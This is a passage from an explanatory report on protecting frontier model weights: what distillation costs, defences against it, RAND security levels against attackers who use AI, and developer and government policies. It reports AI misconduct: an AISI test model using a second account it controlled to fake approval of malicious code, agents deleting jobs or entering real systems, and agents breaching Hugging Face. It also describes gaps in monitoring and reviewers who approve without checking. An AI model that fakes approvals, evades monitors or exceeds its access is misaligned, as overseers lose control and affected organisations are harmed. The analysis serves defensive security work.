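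16,000,000 × 2,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $640,000

An OC3 crime syndicate, with the $1 million budget RAND assigns it, could afford this. If it could buy access at the 97% discount that some criminals advertise, it would pay about $19,000, although a seller might struggle to supply that much access without the developer noticing. An amateur with $1,000 could buy 25,000 answers at full price.

It is unclear whether 25,000 answers would help much. Anthropic found that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but some of those campaigns collected many millions, so "fewer" could still be far more than 25,000. A small set is probably more useful for teaching one narrow skill than for copying a frontier model's general ability.

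#### Training the student

Engineers commonly estimate the work of training a model as

number of calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens of answers would take 5.8 × 10²¹ calculations. An accelerator performing 400 trillion calculations per second would need about 4,000 hours, which would cost $16,000 at $4 an hour. Ten accelerators would finish in under three weeks. Without a discount, the answers in this example would cost forty times as much as the training.

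That assumes the student already has general knowledge and can write. Pre-training it from scratch on, for example, 15 trillion tokens would take about 470 times as many calculations and cost about $7.5 million. A copier who starts with an open-weight model avoids this expense and doesn't need most of the expertise that pre-training requires. The companies in the advisory could pre-train their own models, but a small team can now start with an open-weight one.

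A small student may never be as good as the best model that anyone can download. The obvious way to improve on Kimi K3 is to start with it, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Adjusting every weight usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training would need 45 TB. That would take 318 accelerators and cost about $30,000 a day. Adjusting only a small share of the weights would be cheaper but might teach the student less.

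A small team can afford to distil a frontier model into a small model, or can download a large open-weight model for free. Downloading is probably better for most purposes. Distilling makes sense if the team wants a specialised model that is cheap to run, or an ability that no open-weight model has yet.

The best student's potential gains are also limited. If the accusations are right, several expert companies had millions of answers from American models, yet by Epoch AI's measure the best open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That is a short delay, but the companies also had their own research and large computing budgets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a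 fraction of the cost. The word "appear" matters because a student can do well on familiar tests without matching its teacher elsewhere.

The cost may also be higher than it appears. The advisory says that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes what it spent on distilled data. A newcomer who used that figure to budget for building a frontier model would leave out both the data and the staff.

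### Which part can AI do for a novice?

An AI assistant probably helps most with the data work. Somebody has to choose prompts, spot bad answers, put everything into a consistent format, run the training and test the result. Much of this is ordinary programming, which coding agents do well, and public software exists for the training.

Anthropic's September report describes companies that trained models on Claude's outputs and also used Claude to help build their training systems. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs. Z.ai used it to filter training data, grade other models' answers and write new tasks. Alibaba used it to build software for model development and to research model architectures.

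But these companies already employed experts, so their conduct is weak evidence of what novices could do. SenseTime's engineers could presumably have written the pipeline themselves, and Claude may only have saved them time. They would also have known what to ask for and noticed when a training run was going wrong. Someone without that knowledge might end up with a model that writes fluently but has become worse at everything else.

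A novice or an agent can catch some of these failures by running public tests before and after training. Distillers have an advantage here over someone trying to run a stolen, unreleased model, because they can always ask the teacher the same question and compare their answers. It is harder to work out why the student fell short and what data would fix the problem.

Researchers could measure how much an AI agent helps novices copy a model by giving them all the same open-weight model, budget and permitted answers from a teacher model, letting only half of them use the agent, and comparing the student models the two groups train. Anthropic's reports contain no such comparison.

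AI helps much less with obtaining money, computing power and accounts. An agent may automate requests, but someone still has to pay for them. Agents that the UK AI Security Institute tested in 2025 had trouble passing identity checks. A human can instead buy access from a reseller, which requires little expertise with or without AI. Copiers also don't have to query the teacher model themselves. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from companies that had recorded their users' exchanges with Claude.

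For a low-skilled person, though, downloading a model that experts have already distilled and published is usually easier than distilling one. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 already has whatever capability it gained from Claude, without having had to understand how distillation works.

### How developers try to prevent it

Developers can't simply block the answers, so they try to work out who is asking, reduce what each answer reveals, or make it possible to recognise a copy later.

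#### Checking accounts and limiting requests

Capping the number of requests per account works well against a copier with one account but poorly against one with thousands. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. With a daily cap of 100 requests per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that rate. That would have made the campaign harder, but one reseller alone had about 20,000 accounts.

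The cap would not have affected the requests Moonshot passed on from its customers. Almost 300,000 of these came from 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. The users in OpenAI's case averaged four prompts each over two days. Ordinary customers send far more than that, so a developer has to find what the accounts have in common.

Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same reseller and tries to trace the traffic to an organisation before acting against all of it. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that look suspicious. But when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. OpenAI responded to the July campaign with stricter controls on new accounts and shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

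Automatic detection also flags innocent users. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is a distiller, and that a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so only about 8% of flagged users would be distillers. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever distillers are rare and the detector isn't extremely accurate.

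The advisory suggests that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. Bad data can damage a student model more than missing data, because the copier may not notice it. But The Next Web raises the serious objection that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Asking for identification does less harm, since a real customer can provide it and carry on. The advisory does recommend informing legitimate researchers, but that helps only those the developer recognises.

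#### Withholding the reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and that text is valuable to someone training a copy. A final answer that is a single number gives the copy almost nothing to imitate, while a thousand tokens of reasoning give it a thousand predictions to learn from and show how to reach the answer.

Leading developers therefore hide the full reasoning, and Claude provides a summary instead. In 2026, outside researchers found a flaw that could expose the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers reported the flaw and could no longer exploit it after the companies responded. OpenAI says the operators in July used a similar flaw, which it has fixed.

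Hiding the model's reasoning makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, because a final answer that includes an explanation still contains useful steps. It also prevents honest customers from seeing how the model reached a conclusion, which they may want to do before relying on it.

#### Marking the answers

A developer could hide a watermark in a model's answers. Whenever several next tokens are about equally good, the model slightly favours those on a secret list, which changes at every position. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the text uses tokens from the list. Watermarks in the weights are separate and identify a stolen file.

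A student that learns from marked answers may pick up a faint version of the preference. Suppose that unmarked text uses listed tokens 50% of the time and the student uses them 51% of the time. In a sample of n tokens, the difference measured in standard errors is

z = (0.51 − 0.50) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n) = 0.02 × √n

A sample of 40,000 tokens gives z = 4, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. The investigator can easily collect that much text from a public model. But if the student learned from several teachers, or the copier processed the answers before training, the preference could be too weak to detect. A watermark also helps only after the student exists, as evidence that somebody copied the model. Anthropic's reports don't list output watermarks among its defences.

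#### Refusing or restricting access

Safeguards against misuse can keep a model's dangerous abilities from being copied, even though the copy doesn't inherit the safeguards. Before it released GLM 5.3, Z.ai allegedly tried to distil hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's restrictions on cyber requests spoiled so much of the data that Z.ai gave up. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

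One developer's precautions may therefore just shift the copying to another developer's model. They may also protect less than this case suggests, if Anthropic is right that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from answers about other subjects. Z.ai evidently thought it needed direct examples, since it looked for a less guarded teacher model.

A developer can protect a model better by not offering it to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. A government cannot distil a model kept entirely inside the laboratory, because it cannot collect the model's answers. It would have to get into the laboratory's systems or find someone who already has access.

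## How should protection change if attackers have AI?

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it would probably stop. If AI makes those attackers more capable, a company's existing measures qualify for a lower level.

Suppose a laboratory has built a system to stop OC3 attackers, such as a crime syndicate. A thief has to get past two independent layers of defence. The syndicate has a 30% chance at each, so its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If a system stops an attacker by keeping their chance below 20%, the threshold RAND uses for individual methods, this system meets SL3. Now suppose AI tools double the syndicate's chance at any layer that depends on digital skill. The 30% and the doubling are invented for this example.

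| | Chance at first layer | Chance at second layer | Chance of the whole theft | Still SL3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 30% | 9% | Yes |
| AI, both layers digital | 60% | 60% | 36% | No |
| AI, second layer needs an employee's consent | 60% | 30% | 18% | Barely |

If the laboratory with two digital layers added a third, the syndicate would still have a 22% chance of getting through (0.6³). A third layer that better hacking can't open would reduce that chance to 11%. So a laboratory whose attackers have AI needs more protection, and a layer of this kind adds more than another digital one.

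Under RAND's classes, a syndicate with good AI tools could now count as OC4. The system would then keep its security level, but that level would protect the laboratory against fewer of the people who might attack it.

If AI has moved small skilled teams up by about one class for digital attacks, a laboratory needs roughly one more level of digital protection to be as safe from them as before. Moving up a level is slow. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting to SL3, while some were much lower. This was her own impression, since laboratories don't publish their levels. Her task force hoped to make SL5 possible within three years. AI models, by contrast, can improve substantially at hacking within a couple of months, as their results on AISI's 32-step attack showed.

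### Defences that rely on slow or unskilled attackers

Large companies have internal systems that outsiders don't understand, with home-made tools and undocumented connections between machines. An intruder has to work out where the weights are and which accounts can reach them. This confusion slows intruders down, though hardly anyone plans it as a defence. It slows an AI agent much less, because the agent can read code and thousands of messages quickly. A complicated system still offers more places to attack. Thiergart thinks a laboratory would have to simplify its systems radically to reach SL5.

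Slow patching is also safe only if attackers are slow. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. If a company takes 30 days to install repairs and attackers need 40 days to turn one into a working attack, the attackers are too late. If AI cuts their time to two days, the company is exposed for 28 days. To avoid that exposure, it would have to install every repair within two days, and some repairs would interrupt training runs that last for weeks. Employees' laptops are easier to keep up to date. In October 2024, Anthropic was already planning to update them automatically and to restrict access for any that fell behind (Anthropic, 2026).

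Limits on how long a login lasts may also need to change. Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that its most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so that a stolen login soon becomes useless. But by CrowdStrike's figures, ARTEX can send as many commands in 1.6 minutes as a person working by hand sends in an hour, and nobody could work with a login that expired after 1.6 minutes. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid login. An attacker then has to work from inside the company's network, however fast their tools are.

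### Defences that also hold against skilled attackers

Other measures remove opportunities for attack rather than making them harder to exploit. Egress limits are one example, since a cap on outgoing data applies to experts and beginners alike. The measures below also remove opportunities, but all of them make researchers' work slower or less flexible.

#### Fewer copies

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the worst-protected copy matters most. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being badly exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 39% with 50 copies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 5% with five. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

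With fewer copies, researchers have to wait for shared machines and can't take a model elsewhere for a quick experiment. Selling the model also limits how far a company can cut the number of copies. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through three large cloud providers, and presumably each provider's data centres need the weights.

#### Interfaces that don't hand over the file

Most people who use a model at work never need to read all its weights. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let employees run or train a model but not copy it. An attacker who takes over a researcher's account then gets only that limited access, not the weights file.

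This is hardest on people who study a model's inner workings, because they may need numbers that the interface doesn't provide. Engineers have to extend the interface for each new kind of experiment, and every extension might create a way to extract the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a trial in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through such interfaces. The trial was one of seven candidates for ambitious security projects in February 2026, and Anthropic chose two others.

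#### Approval by two people

Under two-person approval, an employee who wants access to the weights must get a colleague's consent. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, and the system picks the second person at random, both people would be willing to help in only about one pair in 10,000. Better hacking doesn't improve those odds as long as the attacker can't forge the approval.

An attacker can still deceive the second person, who may not be paying attention. Anthropic observed this in a related setting, where its coding agent asks employees to approve commands. Their review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop being careful because nearly all the commands are harmless. If a team makes 50 requests a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking takes somebody more than four hours a day, so they will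 be tempted to click "approve" without checking. The remedy is to make requests rare, which again requires interfaces that don't expose the file.

Approval from a second account also doesn't guarantee that a second person reviewed the change. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, describes AISI tests in July 2026 in which a model without its usual safeguards tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The model used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A laboratory can make this harder by requiring each approver to use a physical key, as Anthropic does for logins. An AI agent can't physically touch the key, though it might persuade the owner to.

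#### Isolated hardware

Isolation removes the network route altogether, so a remote attacker needs someone on site.

Isolating networks is so burdensome that Anthropic has changed its mind about it at least once. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity researchers would lose, and that it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It gave no figure for the lost productivity. It had also put little effort into the matching physical security, without which someone could defeat the isolation by getting into the room.

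RAND assumed in 2024 that commercial models need to be available online and that this limits how far they can be isolated. Thiergart considered it an open question whether a company could serve a model at SL5 at all. Isolating an unreleased model that only employees use wouldn't reduce sales, and such a model is also the one a state would most like to steal. But its users are researchers, who may be even less willing than customers to accept the restrictions. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert, and that strict government-style separation of information would slow the industry too much.

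#### Encryption during use

Weights can stay encrypted on a disk, but an ordinary computer must decrypt them in memory to use them, and an intruder with full control of the machine can read them there. Confidential computing prevents this with chips that decrypt data only inside a protected area. A key server releases the key to the chip only after verifying that the chip is running an approved version of the software. An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, sees only encrypted data.

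Confidential computing slows researchers somewhat and blocks many of their usual debugging tools, which work by reading memory. Researchers also have to get new code approved before it can access the weights, which is awkward for people who rewrite their code several times a day. Another candidate Anthropic didn't choose in February was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout research and development.

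None of these measures is completely independent of the attacker's skill, because software usually enforces them and an AI agent might find a flaw in the approval system or the protected chip. They still compare well with obscurity, because the laboratory can keep that software small and check it thoroughly. RAND's move from software to hardware enforcement at SL4 follows the same reasoning.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

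Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages that attackers lack. A company has its own source code, can test a program before releasing it, and can fix a flaw once for everyone. A frontier laboratory can also use its strongest models to search its own systems for flaws before a thief has comparable models.

There is some evidence from 2026 that developers can use AI to find weaknesses in their own safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and compared it with a programme that pays outside experts to do the same. On 24 combinations of a question and a safeguard, the system did better than the best human in 23 and matched them in the other. It took one or two days, while the humans took weeks to months. Anthropic judged its own test, and getting past a model's safeguards is a different skill from breaking into a network,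 but the result suggests that a developer can now find some weaknesses faster with AI than outside experts can.

AI also speeds up the response to a break-in. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), AI helped Hugging Face detect the July intrusion and reconstruct what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days, which let it keep up with the attacker.

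Fake weights might be especially effective against AI attackers. In 2024, Anthropic planned to plant decoys, including false model weights, that no honest employee has a reason to open. A person might grow suspicious of a file that is too easy to reach, but an agent that quickly tries every lead is likely to open it. Amazon and Symantec have already recorded agents doing much the same with decoy servers. Attackers will presumably build agents that check more carefully, though these would be somewhat slower.

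AI may favor attackers because they need only one opening. Suppose a laboratory's systems contain 200 flaws, and an attacker with AI has a 20% chance of finding each. If the laboratory uses AI to repair 95% of them, ten remain, and the attacker has an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it repairs 99.5%, one remains and the chance is 20%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, which are often the hardest, and the laboratory can't make some of them itself. For example, Cathedral got into Anthropic through other companies' business software, which Anthropic couldn't have repaired.

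Finding a flaw has also become quicker than getting everyone to install the fix. In *AI security policy*, a working draft from July, ekr (2026) acknowledges some progress in using AI to secure software but concludes that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Anthropic seems to agree about its own weights. According to rud.is, the company believes that models are improving faster than defences are maturing, and that new data centres at different providers give thieves more places to attack.

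Repairing software flaws also doesn't stop attackers who use valid keys, as many did in the 2026 intrusions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that the greater danger is AI making every stage of an intrusion faster and broader with fewer resources, and that commentators worry too much about AI inventing attacks on software. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated AI agents, and no longer in technical skill.

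#### Monitoring that is always on

In principle, AI monitoring could make up for all this, because software can watch every account at all hours. In practice companies watch only part of what happens. rud.is lists how much of its internal AI traffic Anthropic checked by mid-2026. It checked all of the traffic in one category and a quarter in another, but only 0.2% of a broad category of requests in which models use tools. If an agent made 100 such requests, the chance that the monitor would see even one is

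1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

and the monitor would still have to recognise it as harmful. Filters then reduce the alarms to about 50 cases a week for people to review. More checking costs more computing, so this is partly a question of money, which frontier laboratories have.

Two incidents show the effect of gaps in monitoring. In the first, an employee outside Anthropic's monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources, and a helper agent it started deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. In the second, Claude models entered three real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment at another company. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic found these break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted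 it to review its records. A thief who copied weights without deleting anything would give people less reason to investigate.

The evidence suggests that attackers currently have the advantage against a laboratory's offices and suppliers, where the systems are many and varied and the laboratory controls only some of them. Defenders could have the advantage on the machines that hold the weights, if the laboratory keeps those machines few and their software simple. It can then check every request and repair nearly every flaw, and its best models will help it more there than in the rest of the company. Laboratories have to do that work before they gain the advantage, and Anthropic's roadmap sets July 2027 as the target for most of its planned security improvements.

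### What developers and governments require

Developers can promise to stop a certain kind of attacker or to keep certain measures in place. Keeping a promise to stop attackers requires stronger security as AI makes them more capable. Developers who promise only specific measures can leave them unchanged, though according to RAND those measures will gradually provide less protection.

#### Anthropic

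Anthropic protects its stronger models under a standard it calls ASL-3, which aims to stop most attackers from stealing weights. Anthropic names ten controls, among them egress limits, two-person approval and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. It excludes three groups from the standard:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
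- "sophisticated insiders", which covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

How much the second exclusion matters depends on how scarce expertise is. If only about ten non-state groups can build such attacks, excluding them leaves a modest gap. But OpenAI's agents used zero-days against Hugging Face in July, and Thiergart mentions that someone had already used OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025 to find one in the Linux kernel. If AI raises the ten groups to a hundred, Anthropic must either defend against the additional 90 or leave far more attackers outside its standard. The published text doesn't specify which Anthropic would do.

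The third exclusion covers even employees with no unusual skill who have the right access. Anthropic broadened it in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, according to its record of changes, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as today's but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report says that no frontier developer can yet stop the states and insiders it excludes.

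Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by similar rules, so it can rise with attackers' abilities. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic made the change because it thinks that keeping some of its earlier commitments while competitors ignored them would make it fall behind, which it considers bad for safety.

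If a thief can steal an equally capable model from a careless competitor, one laboratory's expensive protection prevents little harm. This argument is weaker when one laboratory is clearly ahead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, its policy commits it to delaying development until it has a strong case that the risk is contained.

The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so a large improvement in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks wouldn't by itself require stronger protection of the weights. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threats, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

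#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a cyber threshold. Models that reach its "High" level in any tracked area need security controls of a matching standard. The framework describes those controls as practices, such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits, and does not map them to RAND's levels. OpenAI took its measures after July 2026, including restricted storage for its research model's weights and new encryption keys, in response to what its own agents had done. These measures should also help against human thieves, who would look for the same exposed copies and keys.

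The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that give significant help with serious cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. Because RAND defines its levels by the attackers they should stop, the protection needed to meet these recommendations should increase as attackers improve, provided that Google reassesses what its measures can stop. SL2 looks low for the first group, though, because it protects against a lone professional, and a model in that group would help lone professionals become more dangerous.

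#### Laws and the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. When they set that goal, they must consider the current and expected capabilities of their own models. This second requirement comes closest to requiring developers to plan for attackers with AI, although a developer could read it as only about how attractive its model is to thieves. The code exempts models less capable than one anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from them.

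California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It doesn't set a minimum level of protection or specify which kinds of attacker the protection should stop. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Such laws let outsiders compare companies, but a company with weak protection can comply by describing it accurately.

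| Document | Attackers covered | Does it adjust to attackers' use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Most non-state attackers, and insiders without access to the weights | No assurance against future attackers |
| Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation | Roughly up to OC4, for the most dangerous models | Yes, but Anthropic won't follow it alone |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | No RAND class | Only through the capability of its own models |
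| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | OC2 to OC4, depending on the model | Indirectly, through RAND's definitions |
| EU code of practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | Partly, through the expected capability of its models |
| California and New York law | Internal and external parties, with no set level | No |

Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft might not have to be reported. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights should count as one. That would be a clear improvement, because the harm from a stolen model might take months to appear, and other laboratories could look for the same attack while it was still in use.

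### What it costs to restrict cyber help

Developers can also protect weights by making their models refuse to help attackers, but the same refusals can obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July. To work out what the intruders had done, its staff needed to show an AI model large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. They first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

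Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and any passwords in it, inside the company. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The company didn't yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, running with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards restrain criminals, but good evidence of how they hinder defenders.

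Hugging Face could solve the problem because it had the hardware and staff to host a large model during an emergency, which a hospital or school probably wouldn't have. SANS, which trains security professionals, repeats Hugging Face's advice to have a suitable model checked and ready before an incident. That is sensible for organisations that can afford it. Smaller ones might share a model or pay a security company to keep one ready.

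David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security flaws after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. Nobody seems to have checked that claim independently.

He is largely right about tasks that open-weight models do equally well. Refusing to read an attack log protects nobody if GLM-5.2 will read it. His argument doesn't apply to abilities that only the newest closed models have, because refusing to help with those delays attackers by several months. Developers should relax their restrictions as open-weight models catch up, and concentrate them on the abilities those models still lack.

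A developer can limit those abilities to vetted defenders. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Vetting takes time, so an organisation that applies after a break-in may get access too late. Each exception also gives attackers another account to steal. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to rud.is. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors did not get the weights.

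Restrictions on use also make the weights more valuable to steal. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but runs behind a wider set of filters on Anthropic's servers. A thief who copied the weights from any server running Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 without those filters. According to rud.is, Anthropic itself is concerned that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft comparatively more attractive. A company that tightens access to a model therefore needs to protect its weights better at the same time.
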